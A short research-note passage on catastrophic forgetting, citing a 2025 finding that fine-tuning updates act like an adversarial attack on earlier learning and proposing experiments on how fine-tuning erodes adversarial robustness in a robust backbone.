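*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that training on a new task acts like an adversarial attack on what the network learned before. The updates tend to follow the few directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply, far more than they would by chance. If the same applies to robustness, clean fine-tuning should reduce it much more than a random weight change of the same size. Comparing the two on a robust backbone would separate damage caused by the direction of the updates from damage caused by their size alone.

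Testing the pretraining images as well would help tell general forgetting apart from the addition of fragile features specific to the new task. General forgetting should make the features less stable on both the pretraining images and the new ones. If fine-tuning mainly adds fragile features, the pretraining images could stay fairly stable. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest tracking attacks on both sets of images during fine-tuning. For a robust backbone, this could start with the sensitivity score, which needs neither labels nor the old head.
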